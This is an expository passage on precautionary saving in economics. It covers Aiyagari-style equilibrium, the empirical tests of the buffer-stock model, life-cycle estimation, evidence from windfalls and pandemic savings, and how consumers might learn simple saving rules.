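In *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, Aiyagari (1993) let households own productive capital. Firms rent this capital and hire the households' labor. As capital accumulates, each machine has fewer workers to run it, so the marginal product of capital (the extra output from one more unit) falls. The interest rate is this marginal product minus depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year.

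Wieland reprints the diagram from the 1994 journal article that made the argument famous. Its vertical axis is the interest rate, R, and its horizontal axis is capital per household. Firms' demand for capital slopes downward, since they will use more only if the rate is lower. The other curve is the average wealth that households want to hold. At low rates they want little, or are in debt up to their limit. As R rises toward 1/β, the amount they want grows without bound, so the curve approaches a horizontal line at 1/β without reaching it. Firms would use only a finite amount of capital at that rate, so the curves must cross below it.

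The step that needs proof is that desired wealth grows without bound as R approaches 1/β. Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026) argue by contradiction in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*. If average wealth stayed bounded in this limit, a stable distribution of wealth would exist at βR = 1. By the Euler equation, every household's consumption would then have to be constant, which is impossible when income remains risky.

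If households faced no risk, their supply curve would be a horizontal line at a return of 1/β. They would hold any amount of capital at that return, and firms' demand would determine how much. Risk therefore leaves the economy with more capital and a lower interest rate.

Diminishing returns are essential to this result. Ma and colleagues assume that the marginal product of capital eventually falls below the rate of depreciation. If a technology instead returned 5% a year on any amount of capital, households with β = 0.96 would have a βR of 1.008, and no amount of saving would lower it. The whole population would then accumulate wealth forever, as one patient household does.

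### How much capital precaution adds

Aiyagari found that precaution raises the saving rate, the share of output that households save, by less than 3 percentage points for moderate and empirically plausible parameters. According to the abstract of the journal article, reprinted as *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (1995), the increase could be 7 to 14 points if earnings were variable and persistent enough.

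A standard textbook economy helps to interpret these numbers. In it, capital earns a share α = 0.36 of output, 8% of capital wears out each year, and the discount factor is β = 0.96. In a stationary equilibrium, saving only replaces worn-out capital, so the saving rate is 0.08 × 0.36/(r + 0.08), where r is the interest rate.

| Added to the saving rate | Saving rate | Interest rate | Capital, relative to no risk | Cost of holding a unit for a year (1 − βR) |
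|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.7% | 4.2% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 points | 26.7% | 2.8% | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| 7 points | 30.7% | 1.4% | 1.5 | 2.7% |
| 14 points | 37.7% | −0.4% | 2.1 | 4.3% |

The last column shows the implicit holding cost that kept the reserve small in Deaton's model. A warehouse manager's holding cost doesn't depend on how much other warehouses hold, but this one rises with the total stock of capital, because more capital lowers the return. Wieland describes this as the market working against precaution by making self-insurance more expensive.

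At the upper end of Aiyagari's range, the interest rate is negative, so the last unit of capital adds less to output than it takes to maintain. The economy could then consume more every year if it held less capital. In the plausible range the economy is far from that point, but even a 3-point rise in the saving rate leaves it with a fifth more capital.

### Do savers accumulate too much?

Aiyagari's households hold too much capital compared with an economy in which everyone could buy full insurance. But that comparison assumes the missing insurance could be provided. In *Constrained efficiency in the neoclassical growth model with uninsurable idiosyncratic shocks*, Dávila, Hong and colleagues (2012) asked whether households would be better off if they all saved a different amount, with insurance still unavailable and the market still setting wages and returns.

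In a two-period economy where households start out identical, they would always be better off if they all saved a little less. Each household treats the return on its savings as safe and fixed. But when everyone saves more, the return falls and wages rise, so households receive some of the extra output as wages. Wages are risky because a household with bad luck earns less.

Suppose ρ = 2, β = 1, and each household starts with one unit and saves K of it. Next period the economy produces √K per household, half of which goes to owners of capital and half to workers. Each household's labor is worth either 0.5 or 1.5 times the average, so it consumes 0.75√K or 1.25√K. In the market, households save 0.379. If they could agree on a common amount, they would choose 0.362. Without risk they would save 0.353, so about two thirds of their precautionary saving is excessive from their own point of view.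 The loss from this excess is equivalent to only less than 0.1% of consumption.

The answer can reverse when households start with different amounts of wealth. Poor households live mainly on wages, and more capital raises wages. A household that saves well below the average therefore wants total saving to rise, while richer households want it to fall. Over a long horizon, luck creates such differences even among households that start equal. A lower return on wealth also slows the growth of this inequality.

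Dávila and colleagues computed three versions of the infinite-horizon model. In one based on unemployment, where wealth is fairly equal, households accumulate slightly too much capital. In one that roughly matches the actual distribution of income and wealth, they accumulate far too little. They also accumulate too little with Aiyagari's own parameters, and under the best policy in that version the rich save more and more and inequality rises forever. Households as a group can therefore hold much more capital than they would with full insurance and still hold less than would be best for them without it. Since the most realistic version gives the largest shortfall, the model offers little support for the view that precaution makes real economies save too much.

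### When the investment itself is risky

Aiyagari's households face risky wages but earn a safe return on their savings. Many actual savers own businesses, whose returns are risky. Angeletos (2006), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Investment Risk and Aggregate Saving*, noted that private firms hold almost half of American capital. The richest fifth of the population owns nearly 95% of non-housing wealth, and the median household in that group has more than half of its non-housing wealth in private business.

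In Angeletos's model, every household runs its own firm, whose productivity varies at random. The household also earns a riskless wage and can lend or borrow at a safe rate. That rate is again below 1/β − 1, but households stop investing in their firms before the return falls to the safe rate, because they demand a premium for risk. If risk lowers the safe rate from 4.2% to 3% and the premium is 2%, firms must earn 5% on average, so there is less capital than there would be without risk.

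The net effect depends on how readily households shift consumption over time. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures this, and in the utility function used here it equals 1/ρ. Angeletos showed that investment risk lowers the capital stock when this elasticity is above roughly

φ/(2 − φ)

where φ is the share of private business in a household's total wealth, including the value of its future wages. If φ is 1, the threshold is 1, which is the dividing line that Sandmo found for a saver with no other income. Plausible versions of the model have φ near 0.3 and a threshold near 0.2, while Angeletos reads the evidence as putting the elasticity around 1 or higher.

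In the baseline calculation, the saving rate is 3.8 percentage points lower than with full insurance, and income is 9% lower. Letting households also buy shares in firms whose risk is fully diversified reduces the fall in saving to 2 points. Income is still 8% lower because households move money away from private firms, which are riskier but more productive.

Using a similar model, Francisco Covas often found that risk instead raised the capital stock. Angeletos attributes most of the difference to Covas's assumptions of a low elasticity and no safe asset. Disagreement about the elasticity leaves the direction of the effect somewhat uncertain, but risky investment clearly weakens the claim that a lack of insurance leads a population to accumulate more.

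### More than one equilibrium

The supply curve in Aiyagari's diagram does not have to slope upward everywhere. When the return falls, saving becomes less rewarding, but a household also has to put aside more today to have the same reserve next year. A household that is worried enough about a bad year may therefore save more.

Walsh and Young (2025) searched for cases in which this produces several equilibria. Their paper, *Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith*, appears on the program of the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting. They solved the model for 24,000 random combinations of parameters, half of which replaced the lowest income with a disaster in which the household earns almost nothing. They found three equilibria in each of 250 combinations, all of which included the disaster.

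At the lowest of the three equilibrium returns, households lose money on their savings but still hoard capital. If households are so frightened that they consume almost nothing, nearly all output goes into replacing worn-out capital. Output is then about δK, where δ is the rate of depreciation and K is the capital stock. Capital earns a share α of output, so the rental rate, which is what each unit earns before depreciation, is about αδ, and the net return is about −(1 − α)δ. In half of the 250 cases, the lowest rental rate was within 2% of αδ.

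In Walsh and Young's main example, β is 0.97, ρ is 2.4, α is 0.3 and 42% of capital wears out each year. Savers lose about 10% a year in the equilibrium with the highest return and about 29% in the one with the lowest. The lowest-return equilibrium has roughly 3.6 times as much capital as the highest-return one.

Expectations alone can move this economy from one equilibrium to another. If everyone expects returns to fall, they save more, and the extra capital makes returns fall. Moving from the equilibrium with the highest return to the one with the lowest takes about 20 periods. Almost every household ends up worse off, but the very poorest gain from higher wages, and wealth becomes more equal.

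These hoarding equilibria probably don't describe any actual economy well. Walsh and Young found none with depreciation below about 19% a year, and they concede that the rate in their main example is not standard. They also found none with ρ below about 1.5 or when income was much less persistent than in that example. Their results do show that impatience and diminishing returns are not enough to keep a group's reserve modest. When a disaster is bad enough and savings decay fast, each household's reserve is finite, but the group may use almost all its output to maintain the total.

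### Savers who plan for the worst

All of these households know the true probabilities of good and bad years. Ma and colleagues consider ones that do not trust them. In their model the value of a plan is

Vₜ = u(cₜ) − (β/θ) · ln E[e^(−θVₜ₊₁)]

where θ measures risk sensitivity. As θ approaches zero this becomes ordinary expected utility. With a larger θ, the household acts as if outcomes that leave it worse off were more likely than they are.

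Such pessimism does not remove the ceiling on an individual's wealth when βR is below 1 and absolute risk aversion fades at high consumption. It changes the weight a household puts on each possible income but adds no worse incomes, and at high wealth even the worst one hardly matters. Ma and colleagues also prove that average wealth still diverges as R approaches 1/β, provided that a high income today never makes low incomes more likely tomorrow. A stationary equilibrium therefore exists at every level of θ, with R below 1/β.

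More pessimism (a higher θ) increases saving when income is independent from year to year, and the equilibrium interest rate then falls. When income is persistent, more pessimism can reduce saving, contrary to a result that Antoine Bommier and François Le Grand published in 2019.

Ma and colleagues give an example with three periods, u(c) = √c, β = 0.75 and R = 1. In the middle period, income is equally likely to be 1 or about 1.56. In the last period, the household has a 25% chance of earning 1. Otherwise it earns 9 if its middle income was low and 81 if it was high. A household with θ = 0 gives the two middle incomes equal weight and saves nothing at the start. At θ = 0.69, it puts 64% weight on the low income and saves. At θ = 1.10, that weight falls to 62%, and the household again saves nothing.

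The weight drops because a more pessimistic household counts less on the distant prospect of earning 81. It then sees less advantage in the high middle income over the low one, so it worries less about which it will get. Ma and colleagues show that, for the same reason, raising θ from one intermediate value to another can reduce total saving and raise the equilibrium interest rate. However, any positive θ lowers the equilibrium interest rate compared with θ = 0, or both the lowest and the highest rate if there are several.

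## Do households hold a target buffer? (from 1994)

If the buffer-stock model describes real households, those with riskier incomes should hold more wealth, other things equal. A household should also spend freely when its wealth is above target and rebuild its savings when it is below. Both predictions are hard to check because surveys record a household's wealth but not its reasons for holding it. The same bank balance may be a reserve against losing a job, a deposit on a house or savings for retirement.

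### Does riskier income lead to more wealth?

The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the source of the income risk estimates in Carroll's model, also has data on wealth for some years. Carroll and Samwick (1997) used these data in *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth* to show that people with more uncertain incomes hold systematically more wealth. But wealth responded less to uncertainty about permanent income than implied by a standard life-cycle model in which patient people start saving for retirement early. They concluded that people behave like buffer-stock savers for most of their working lives.

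Carroll and Samwick (1998), in *How Important Is Precautionary Saving?*, then estimated how much wealth comes from precautionary saving. They related each household's wealth to measures of its income uncertainty and calculated how much the sample would own if everyone faced as little uncertainty as the safest group. They attributed 32% to 50% of the sample's total wealth to uncertainty above that level. Their estimate in a 1995 version of the study was 39% to 46%.

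Hurst, Kennickell and colleagues (2006), in *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners*, repeated the exercise and traced the large estimate to one group. They published the final version in 2010. Their sample has 2,144 households with heads aged 26 to 50 and positive net worth, observed in 1984 or 1994, and their equation follows Carroll and Samwick:

ln W = a₀ + a₁ ln y + a₂V + a₃v + controls

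W is the household's wealth and y its permanent income. V and v are the variances of its permanent and temporary income shocks, estimated from several years of income. Because so few years give poor estimates, the researchers predict the variances from occupation, industry, local unemployment and similar facts. The estimates of a₂ and a₃ therefore depend largely on comparing kinds of worker, such as laborers and professionals. The researchers then set both variances to zero and calculate how much predicted wealth falls.

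Hurst and colleagues estimate that 47% of wealth in the whole sample comes from precautionary saving. They then split the sample into households that own a business and those that do not.

| Sample and measure of wealth | Share of wealth attributed to income risk |
|---|---|
| All households, total net worth | 47% |
| Households without a business, total net worth | −4% |
| Business owners, total net worth | 33% |
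| Business owners, leaving out business wealth | 15% |
| Business owners, leaving out business wealth, with food spending as the guide to permanent income | 8% |
| All households, with the same two changes | under 10% |

Pooling two groups can create an effect that exists in neither. Suppose two employees have income variances of 0.04 and 0.06 and each owns 100, while two business owners have variances of 0.08 and 0.12 and each owns 300. Wealth does not vary with risk within either pair, but a straight line fitted through all four points rises by about 29 for every extra 0.01 of variance. A researcher who trusted that line would attribute all of these people's wealth to risk.

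Real business owners hold nearly three times as much wealth as other households and face nearly twice as much income risk. Hurst and colleagues give several reasons other than precaution for the extra wealth. Owners are less likely to have an employer pension, are more likely to want to leave a bequest, and earn higher returns because their investments are riskier. Being rich does not by itself explain the result. The estimate is still 40% without the top fifth of earners and 35% without stockholders, because about one household in six in those samples still owns a business.

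Carroll and Samwick knew that their estimate of the effect of risk on wealth fell to roughly zero when they excluded farmers and the self-employed. They preferred to keep both groups, arguing that an effect of risk can be seen only among people whose risks differ, and that these groups differ most from everyone else. That is a reasonable defense, but it does not explain why the effect nearly disappears among the self-employed alone, where Hurst and colleagues attribute only 8% of wealth to risk.

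These small estimates are less precise than they look. For households without a business, the 95% confidence interval runs from −40% to 12%, which rules out the old estimate of one half but is too wide to locate the true value. Only about 415 households own a business, and the estimate for them falls from 33% to 8% only after two changes in measurement. Both changes are sensible, since wealth held in a firm is a poor reserve against that firm's failure, but each was a judgment call. Cautious people may also choose safe jobs and still save a lot, which would hide part of the effect of risk on saving.

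The share also depends on the benchmark. Everyone faces some income risk, and when Hurst and colleagues compare their full sample with the safest occupation instead of with zero risk, the share falls from 47% to 25%. Carroll and Samwick also used their safest group as the benchmark.

### How much people say they need

Another approach is to ask households directly. In 1995, the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which measures American households' wealth, added a question about how much the family needs in savings for emergencies and other unexpected events. In *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, Kennickell and Lusardi (2005) treated the answers from 1995 and 1998 as a measure of target wealth.

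The question avoids several problems with the regressions. A family that has just lost a job may have little wealth left, but its answer should still reflect how much it would like to have. The answer also covers risks besides lost earnings, including medical bills, broken cars and a longer life than expected. In 1995, about 97% of respondents could give at least a range.

| Group | Median amount needed | Median, relative to normal income | Share with net worth below that amount |
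|---|---|---|---|
| Working households without a business | $5,000 | 10% | 17% |
| Households aged 62 or over without a business | $7,600 | 35% | 14% |
| Business owners | $10,000 | 16% | 5% |

Almost everyone wants some reserve, but the typical working household wants only about five weeks' income. Carroll's simulated households with 3% income growth held about five months' income on average. Deaton's, who faced no risk of zero income, held less than one month's. Because a minority of people in the survey name very large sums, the mean across all households is 64% of normal income, while the median is 14%.

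The stated amounts add up to 8% of American households' net worth, or about 20% of their financial assets. Older households and business owners make up 35% of the population and account for 65% of the total. Kennickell and Lusardi suggest that earlier estimates varied so widely partly because studies differed in whether they included these groups. Hurst and colleagues used the 1995 answers to check their regressions and found that stated reserves were about 6% of the assets of households under 50.

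The answers vary roughly as target wealth should. They rise with state unemployment rates, and people who have a good idea of next year's income name smaller sums. The distribution hardly changed between 1995 and 1998, although the stock market was making many respondents richer. If people had been reporting a fraction of their wealth, their answers should have risen with it.

The survey answers may not measure the same thing as the regressions. A family with a large retirement account might say that it needs $5,000 for emergencies while counting on the account for anything worse. Kennickell and Lusardi acknowledge that respondents may also forget their budgets and name the amount they would like, or think only of small and immediate risks.

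A comparison with Italy gives another reason for caution. The Bank of Italy put a similar question to households in 2002 and 2004, and the median answer for those with heads aged 20 to 50 was slightly more than one year's permanent income, about ten times the American figure for working households. Italian incomes may be riskier, and insurance and credit markets there less developed, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a tenfold gap on their own. Small differences in how people understand the question may matter as much.

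### Do households move back toward their target?

A household that wants a reserve does not necessarily adjust its spending to reach it. The Italian survey can be used to test whether households do, because it records their stated targets and their actual wealth and spending. In *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving*, Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2007) derived how these three should be related if the model holds.

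As before, m is cash on hand and c is consumption, both relative to permanent income. Let m* be the household's target, so that m − m* is its wealth gap. Since m tends back toward m* in Carroll's model, the gap and the expected change in m must have a negative covariance across a population:

Cov(m − m*, E[mₜ₊₁] − m) < 0

The survey does not record what people expect their wealth to be next year, but the budget equation supplies it:

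E[mₜ₊₁] ≈ (R/G) · e^(σ²) · (m − c) + 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of permanent income shocks. The factor e^(σ²) appears because a fall in permanent income raises the ratio of wealth to income by more than an equal rise lowers it. Putting this into the covariance and rearranging gives

θ = Cov(m − m*, c) / Cov(m − m*, m) > 1 − G/(R · e^(σ²))

The ratio θ measures how much more a household spends for each extra unit of cash above its target. The right side is the least it must spend out of each such unit to stop the gap from persisting.

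That minimum is very low. With Carroll's values (R = 1.04, G = 1.03, σ = 0.1) it is 0.02, so a household that spent three cents of each surplus dollar would exceed it. If income grows faster than the interest rate, the minimum can be zero or negative. Jappelli and colleagues therefore used a more demanding comparison. They simulated 1,000 buffer-stock savers with discount factors between 0.86 and 0.96 and calculated a θ of 0.62 from the simulated data. Varying growth, interest, risk and risk aversion one at a time gave values between 0.45 and 0.76. With values chosen to match Italy, θ was 0.46.

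In the real data, with 5,911 observations of households whose heads were aged 20 to 50, θ was 0.012. This means a household with an extra €1,000 above its target spends about €12 more a year, compared with €460 for the simulated Italian households. At the Italian values of growth, interest and risk, even the weak minimum is 0.035, so the estimate is too low to pass either version of the test.

Jappelli and colleagues looked for groups that might behave differently. The estimate was 0.020 for households under 30, 0.008 for the self-employed and 0.017 for employees. An earlier wave of the survey asked what people would pay to receive a €5,000 lottery prize at once instead of in a year. Estimates for the more impatient respondents were similarly small, at 0.011 to 0.025. Following the same households from 2002 to 2004, which removes any fixed differences in how thrifty they are, lowered the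 estimate to 0.007.

Errors in reported wealth would also push θ down. Under the formula Jappelli and colleagues derive, a true value of 0.62 would still show up as about 0.49 if error made up a fifth of the variation in measured cash, roughly the largest share consistent with the survey's reliability checks. Error would have to account for about 95% of the variation to reduce 0.62 to 0.012.

The more serious doubt is about what counts as cash on hand. The main estimate includes houses and businesses at full value, and the alternatives include them at no less than a quarter of it. On the main measure, a family whose house has doubled in price is far above its target, but it can't easily spend the gain. The estimates hardly change when property is given less weight, which is reassuring, but a version with only liquid assets would have tested the model better.

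The target respondents reported may also differ from the model's. They said what they needed for emergencies, while m* in Carroll's model is a target for everything the household owns. A family that keeps saving for retirement after meeting its emergency need contradicts a model in which precaution is the only reason to hold wealth, but is consistent with the idea that people keep an emergency reserve and top it up after drawing on it.

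Some of the Italian evidence is based on households' actual wealth rather than their stated targets. Between 2002 and 2004, the median household with less than €10,000 in cash on hand added €4,000 to it, as a buffer-stock saver would. But the median household with more than €60,000 added €6,482, when in the model it would have run its wealth down. Jappelli and colleagues also used seven surveys from 1989 to 2002, covering almost 60,000 households, to estimate how the ratio of cash on hand to permanent income changes with age. The model implies a roughly constant ratio for young households, but the estimated ratio rises from about 2 to 6 between the early twenties and age 50, or from 1.5 to 3 on a narrower definition of wealth. They conclude that young Italians are less impatient, relative to their prudence, than the model requires, or are saving for houses and retirement.

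### When retirement saving takes over

Households also save for retirement, and several economists have built models that combine this motive with precaution. In *The Importance of Precautionary Motives for Explaining Individual and Aggregate Saving*, Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes (1994) simulated people who have imperfect insurance and credit and do not know how long they will live, what they will earn or what medical bills they will face. Their model, in which precaution and a long horizon are both important, matched total American wealth and differences in saving between education groups better than either a pure buffer-stock model or a life-cycle model without these risks.

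A simulation can show that some set of preferences produces the data, but not which preferences people have. In *Consumption Over the Life Cycle* (2002), Gourinchas and Parker estimated those preferences from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which records what American families spend. They first worked out how average income and consumption change with age. They then guessed a discount factor and a degree of risk aversion, solved the household's problem with those values, simulated its spending from age 26 to 65, and adjusted the guess until simulated and actual spending were as close as possible. This is called structural estimation because it estimates the parameters of the household's decision problem rather than those of a curve fitted to the data.

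The evidence comes from comparing spending with income at each age. Early in working life the two rise together, as they do for Carroll's simulated households. Later, spending falls below income as households save. Gourinchas and Parker estimate that the typical household behaves as a buffer-stock saver until around age 40 and saves mainly for retirement afterward.

This agrees with the model's conditions. Jørgensen (2021), in *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters*, re-estimated the model with a similar set-up and got β = 0.944 and ρ = 1.86. With a 3% interest rate, those values give an absolute patience factor of 0.985. A young worker whose permanent income grows by 2% or 3% a year easily satisfies growth impatience. Someone who expects income to drop at retirement does not satisfy it during that part of life, and has reason to build wealth well beyond any emergency reserve.

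The estimate of risk aversion is more sensitive to the model's assumptions than the estimate of the discount factor. Gourinchas and Parker fixed some values in advance, including the interest rate and the chance of earning nothing in a year, and Jørgensen measured how much the results depend on them. Raising the assumed interest rate by 1% of its value (from 3% to 3.03%, say) lowers estimated risk aversion by about 0.9%. Raising the chance of zero income by the same proportion lowers it by 0.4%, because higher income risk and higher risk aversion have much the same effect on spending. The estimated discount factor barely changes in either case.

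The division between buffer and retirement saving barely changes either. The same change in the interest rate alters the gap between the two by about 0.01% at age 30 and 0.13% at age 60. Jørgensen attributes this to the estimation, which forces the model to reproduce actual spending at every age, so when one assumption changes, the estimated preferences shift to keep the saving profile where it was. The check therefore shows only that the split survives different inputs to this model. A different model of why people spend what they earn at 30 might fit the same profile and divide saving differently.

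In 2003 Marco Cagetti fitted a similar model to wealth instead of spending. He chose preferences so that simulated median wealth at each age matched two American surveys, and found low patience and high risk aversion. The median household remained a buffer-stock saver into its fifties, ten years longer than Gourinchas and Parker had found. The difference may arise because average spending gives more weight to well-off families than median wealth does, and those families start saving for retirement sooner.

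In all three approaches, precaution accounts for much of young people's saving, while the stated reserves in the Survey of Consumer Finances are only 8% of wealth. These findings conflict less than they seem to because young households own little. Precaution can dominate their saving and still explain only a small part of the nation's wealth, most of which belongs to older and richer people.

### Windfalls, lost benefits and pandemic savings

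Lottery prizes are a good test of how households spend windfalls, because winners do not choose when to win. In 2021, Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm and Gisle Natvik published a study of Norwegian winners, using tax records that show what each household owns. Households with few liquid assets that won the smallest prizes, around $1,500, spent all of the money within the year. Those with ample liquid assets that won much larger prizes spent slightly less than half.

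The effect runs in the direction the model predicts, and liquid assets mattered even after the researchers allowed for income, education and the rest of the balance sheet. But it is larger than predicted. In Carroll's model, the average household spends only a third of a small windfall within a year, and a wealthy one spends little more than 4%. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because the researchers had to infer spending from the Norwegian records as whatever money was not saved. A new car therefore counts as spending in the year of purchase, even though the household will use it for ten years.

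Predictable losses are a harder test. In 2019, Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel studied the bank accounts of Americans receiving unemployment benefits, which stop after a fixed number of months. Spending dropped sharply when the benefits ran out, although people who saw that date coming should have cut spending earlier and built up a reserve. Ganong and Noel could not reconcile this drop with rational households that merely lack access to credit. Models of short-sighted or present-biased consumers (people who overweight today relative to every later date) fit better. Such people may hold little wealth because they are impatient, as Deaton suggested, but without doing the planning that the theory requires.

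During the pandemic, government payments raised American households' incomes while closed shops and restaurants cut their spending, which pushed their wealth above its usual level. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that by August 2021 households had saved about $2.1 trillion more than the earlier trend implied, and that this excess was gone by March 2024. In Carroll's model, households close half of any gap between wealth and target in just under two years, so a return within about two and a half years is, if anything, faster than the model implies. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimates depend on what people are assumed to have saved without the pandemic, and we can't tell from national totals whether the households that spent the money were the ones that had saved it.

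In *Dissecting Saving Dynamics*, Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer (2012) used a buffer-stock model to interpret the American saving rate, which was stable from the 1960s to the 1980s, fell steadily until 2007 and rose again from 2008 to 2011. In the model, easier credit lowers target wealth, while a fall in wealth or a rise in unemployment risk leaves households below their target, so they save more. The timing fits the model, but a few decades of national data contain few large swings, and credit, house prices and job risk moved together in the biggest of them.

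### Why the rich fit badly

In the buffer-stock model, a very rich household's wealth should fall fairly quickly relative to its income. Under Carroll's calibration (ρ = 2, β = 0.96, R = 1.04, G = 1.03), a household with cash on hand at the target of about 1.4 times its permanent income spends about 1 times that income, and its marginal propensity to consume is never below 0.039. If its ratio of cash on hand to permanent income is 20, it therefore spends at least 1.7 times its permanent income and expects the ratio to fall to 19.4 or less within a year. To keep the ratio at 20, it would have to limit its spending to 1.18 times its permanent income.

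Many wealthy households show no sign of spending down toward a target. The Italians with more than €60,000 in cash on hand, which is not a large sum, were still adding to it. In the American survey, 95% of business owners have net worth at or above the reserve they say they need, and most have far more. If only precaution and impatience drove their saving, these people would be spending down the excess.

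In the model, the desired reserve is proportional to permanent income. But Jappelli and colleagues found that a household with 10% more permanent income names a reserve only about 3% to 6% larger, after controlling for age, education and occupation. Relative to income, the rich therefore want a smaller emergency fund than other people but hold much more wealth, so a stronger desire for safety does not explain their extra wealth.

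Some of that wealth reflects how people become rich. Hurst and colleagues point out that the business owners in a survey are those whose firms have survived. A firm that has done well makes its owner wealthy whether or not the owner planned it, and owners find it hard to sell part of a private company to pay for a holiday. These facts can explain why a family holds a lot of wealth at one moment better than they can explain why it keeps accumulating. To explain the continued accumulation, economists have turned to other motives, such as leaving a bequest or valuing wealth for its own sake, and some of those motives have no finite target.

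### Which predictions survive

The safest finding is that households have a precautionary motive. Nearly all want a positive reserve, and those facing more risk want a larger one. Older models with quadratic utility cannot explain these patterns. The evidence also supports a modest target, at least in the United States, where most working households name an amount closer to Deaton's few weeks of income than to the five months in Carroll's simulations. People with little liquid wealth also do spend more of a windfall than people with a lot.

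The evidence has not supported the claim that precaution explains up to half of all wealth, or the claim that a household's total wealth returns to a target of a few months' income. The Italian test rejects the second claim by a wide margin, and the steady rise of wealth with age is also evidence against it. It remains unclear whether households return to a target for their liquid savings. The lottery and pandemic evidence is consistent with such a target, but the data could look much the same if people saved out of habit and spent whatever was in the account. The behavior of unemployed people when their benefits run out suggests that at least some households do this.

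## Simple saving rules and how long they take to learn (from 2001)

The unemployed Americans who cut their spending only when their benefits ran out may have been short-sighted, or they may not have known how much to save. The optimal consumption function is hard to find because the best amount to spend this year depends on the best amount to spend in every later year, for every possible sequence of incomes. In the mid-1990s, Hubbard and colleagues needed a supercomputer to compute it with realistic medical risks and social insurance.

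Friedman argued in 1953 that people could find roughly optimal behavior by trial and error, without doing the mathematics. Allen and Carroll (2001), in *Individual Learning About Consumption*, tested this argument on a buffer-stock saver. They found that a very simple rule is almost as good as the optimal one, but that a consumer learning alone would need about a million years to find it.

### A rule with two numbers

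Allen and Carroll's consumer has ρ = 3 and β = 0.95, cannot borrow and earns no interest. Income each year is 0.7, 1 or 1.3, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Instead of the exact consumption function, the consumer follows a straight line:

c = 1 + k(m − m*)

Here m* is target cash on hand, and k is the share of any cash above the target that the consumer spends within a year. If the line gives more than the consumer's cash, the consumer spends all the cash.

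The best such rule has m* = 1.243 and k = 0.233. Since income averages 1, the target reserve is 0.243, or about three months' income. A consumer with no savings who earns 1 spends 0.94 and saves 0.06. The consumer spends everything when cash is below 0.93, as Deaton's household does below its threshold.

Allen and Carroll measured a rule's cost as the most a consumer who knows the optimal function would pay, once, to avoid switching to the rule forever. For the best straight line, the cost is 0.003 of a year's income, or $150 for a household earning $50,000. For a rule of spending everything every year, it is 0.57 of a year's income, or $28,500. The straight line does well because it stays close to the optimal curve over the range of cash that consumers usually have, and small departures from an optimal plan make consumers only slightly worse off.

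### A million years of trial and error

A consumer who doesn't know the best values of k and m* could try different ones and see how well each works. Allen and Carroll gave 1,000 simulated consumers 400 combinations to choose from. Each consumer lives by one rule for a number of years, adds up the discounted utility, returns to the original level of savings and repeats the trial. After testing all 400 rules, the consumer picks the one with the highest average. Allen and Carroll count a rule as good if it costs less than 5% of a year's income, and 20 of the 400 rules meet that standard.

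These are the results for consumers who start each trial with no savings:

| Years per trial | Trials per rule | Total years of experience | Chance of picking a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 200 | 800,000 | 13% |
| 50 | 1 | 20,000 | 24% |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 68% |
| 50 | 200 | 4,000,000 | 86% |

A consumer picking at random would have a 5% chance, so 4,000 years of experience are worth almost nothing.

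Short trials are misleading because the benefits of saving come late. With β = 0.95, 60% of the weight in lifetime utility falls after the tenth year. A ten-year trial therefore leaves out most of the harm from ending up with no savings, which is probably why 200 repetitions help so little.

Luck also hides the differences between rules. A rule that only just fails the 5% test leaves the consumer worse off by about 0.0025 a year, while yearly income has a standard deviation of 0.19. Discounting gives most of the weight to the early years, so the consumer has to start the trial again many times rather than live by the rule for longer. If utility were independent from year to year, even an infinitely long trial would be no more precise than a simple average over 39 years.

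Learning takes so long partly because rules close to the best one perform almost equally well, which makes them hard to tell apart. That is only part of the explanation, because after 4,000 years the average consumer still picks a rule that costs 0.29 of a year's income, about half the cost of never saving. Allen and Carroll also considered a cleverer search that compares only four rules, and estimated that it would still take at least 10,000 years.

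### Learning from each year's mistake

Consumers can learn faster by using the Euler equation because it compares only two consecutive years. In *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, Howitt and Özak (2014) proposed a consumer who also follows a linear spending rule but revises it every year. The consumer compares the marginal utility of last year's spending with β times the marginal utility of this year's. If the second is larger, a unit saved last year would have been worth more than a unit spent, so the consumer changes the rule to spend less in similar circumstances.

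Suppose a consumer with ρ = 3 and β = 0.95 spent 1 last year and, after a bad year, can spend only 0.9 now. Last year's marginal utility was 1, and the discounted value of this year's is 0.95/0.9³, or 1.30, so in hindsight the consumer spent too much last year. If a good year had allowed spending of 1.05, the discounted value would have been 0.82, and the consumer would have concluded that last year's spending was too low. Each year's error is mostly luck, but the consumer makes smaller revisions as experience accumulates, so the luck tends to average out.

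Howitt and Özak ran 20,000 simulations for each of several combinations of patience and risk aversion, using Allen and Carroll's income process and starting from random rules. They measured the loss as a percentage of consumption in every year. The chance of a loss of 0.5% or less was close to zero at the start, about 80% after 250 years and above 90% after 500. A permanent loss of 0.5% is worth roughly 10% of one year's income, so this test is about twice as lenient as Allen and Carroll's. This leniency explains only a small part of the difference between 500 years and a million.

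Five hundred years is still much longer than a lifetime, but the average loss fell to about 2% of consumption after 10 years and about 1% after 25, so a consumer could learn a decent rule early in working life.

This consumer needs to know more than Allen and Carroll's does, including the exact shape of the utility function and the highest and lowest possible incomes. The method also rejects any rule under which the consumer never saves or never runs short of cash. But the consumer has to remember only nine numbers, no matter how many rules are possible.

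A person who saves nothing and starts experimenting would probably be worse off at first, and might give up, because in all but one of the combinations, spending everything left consumers better off than the average rule that the method allows. This is no longer true if the worst income is close to zero, because a household without savings then suffers badly. Howitt and Özak also found that consumers learned more slowly when they could borrow a little, since credit made their mistakes less painful.

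### Copying other people

A million consumers who each try a different rule for a year collect about as much information as one consumer would in a million years. Allen and Carroll therefore thought people might learn to save from one another, or from personal finance books, which often recommend something like a target reserve.

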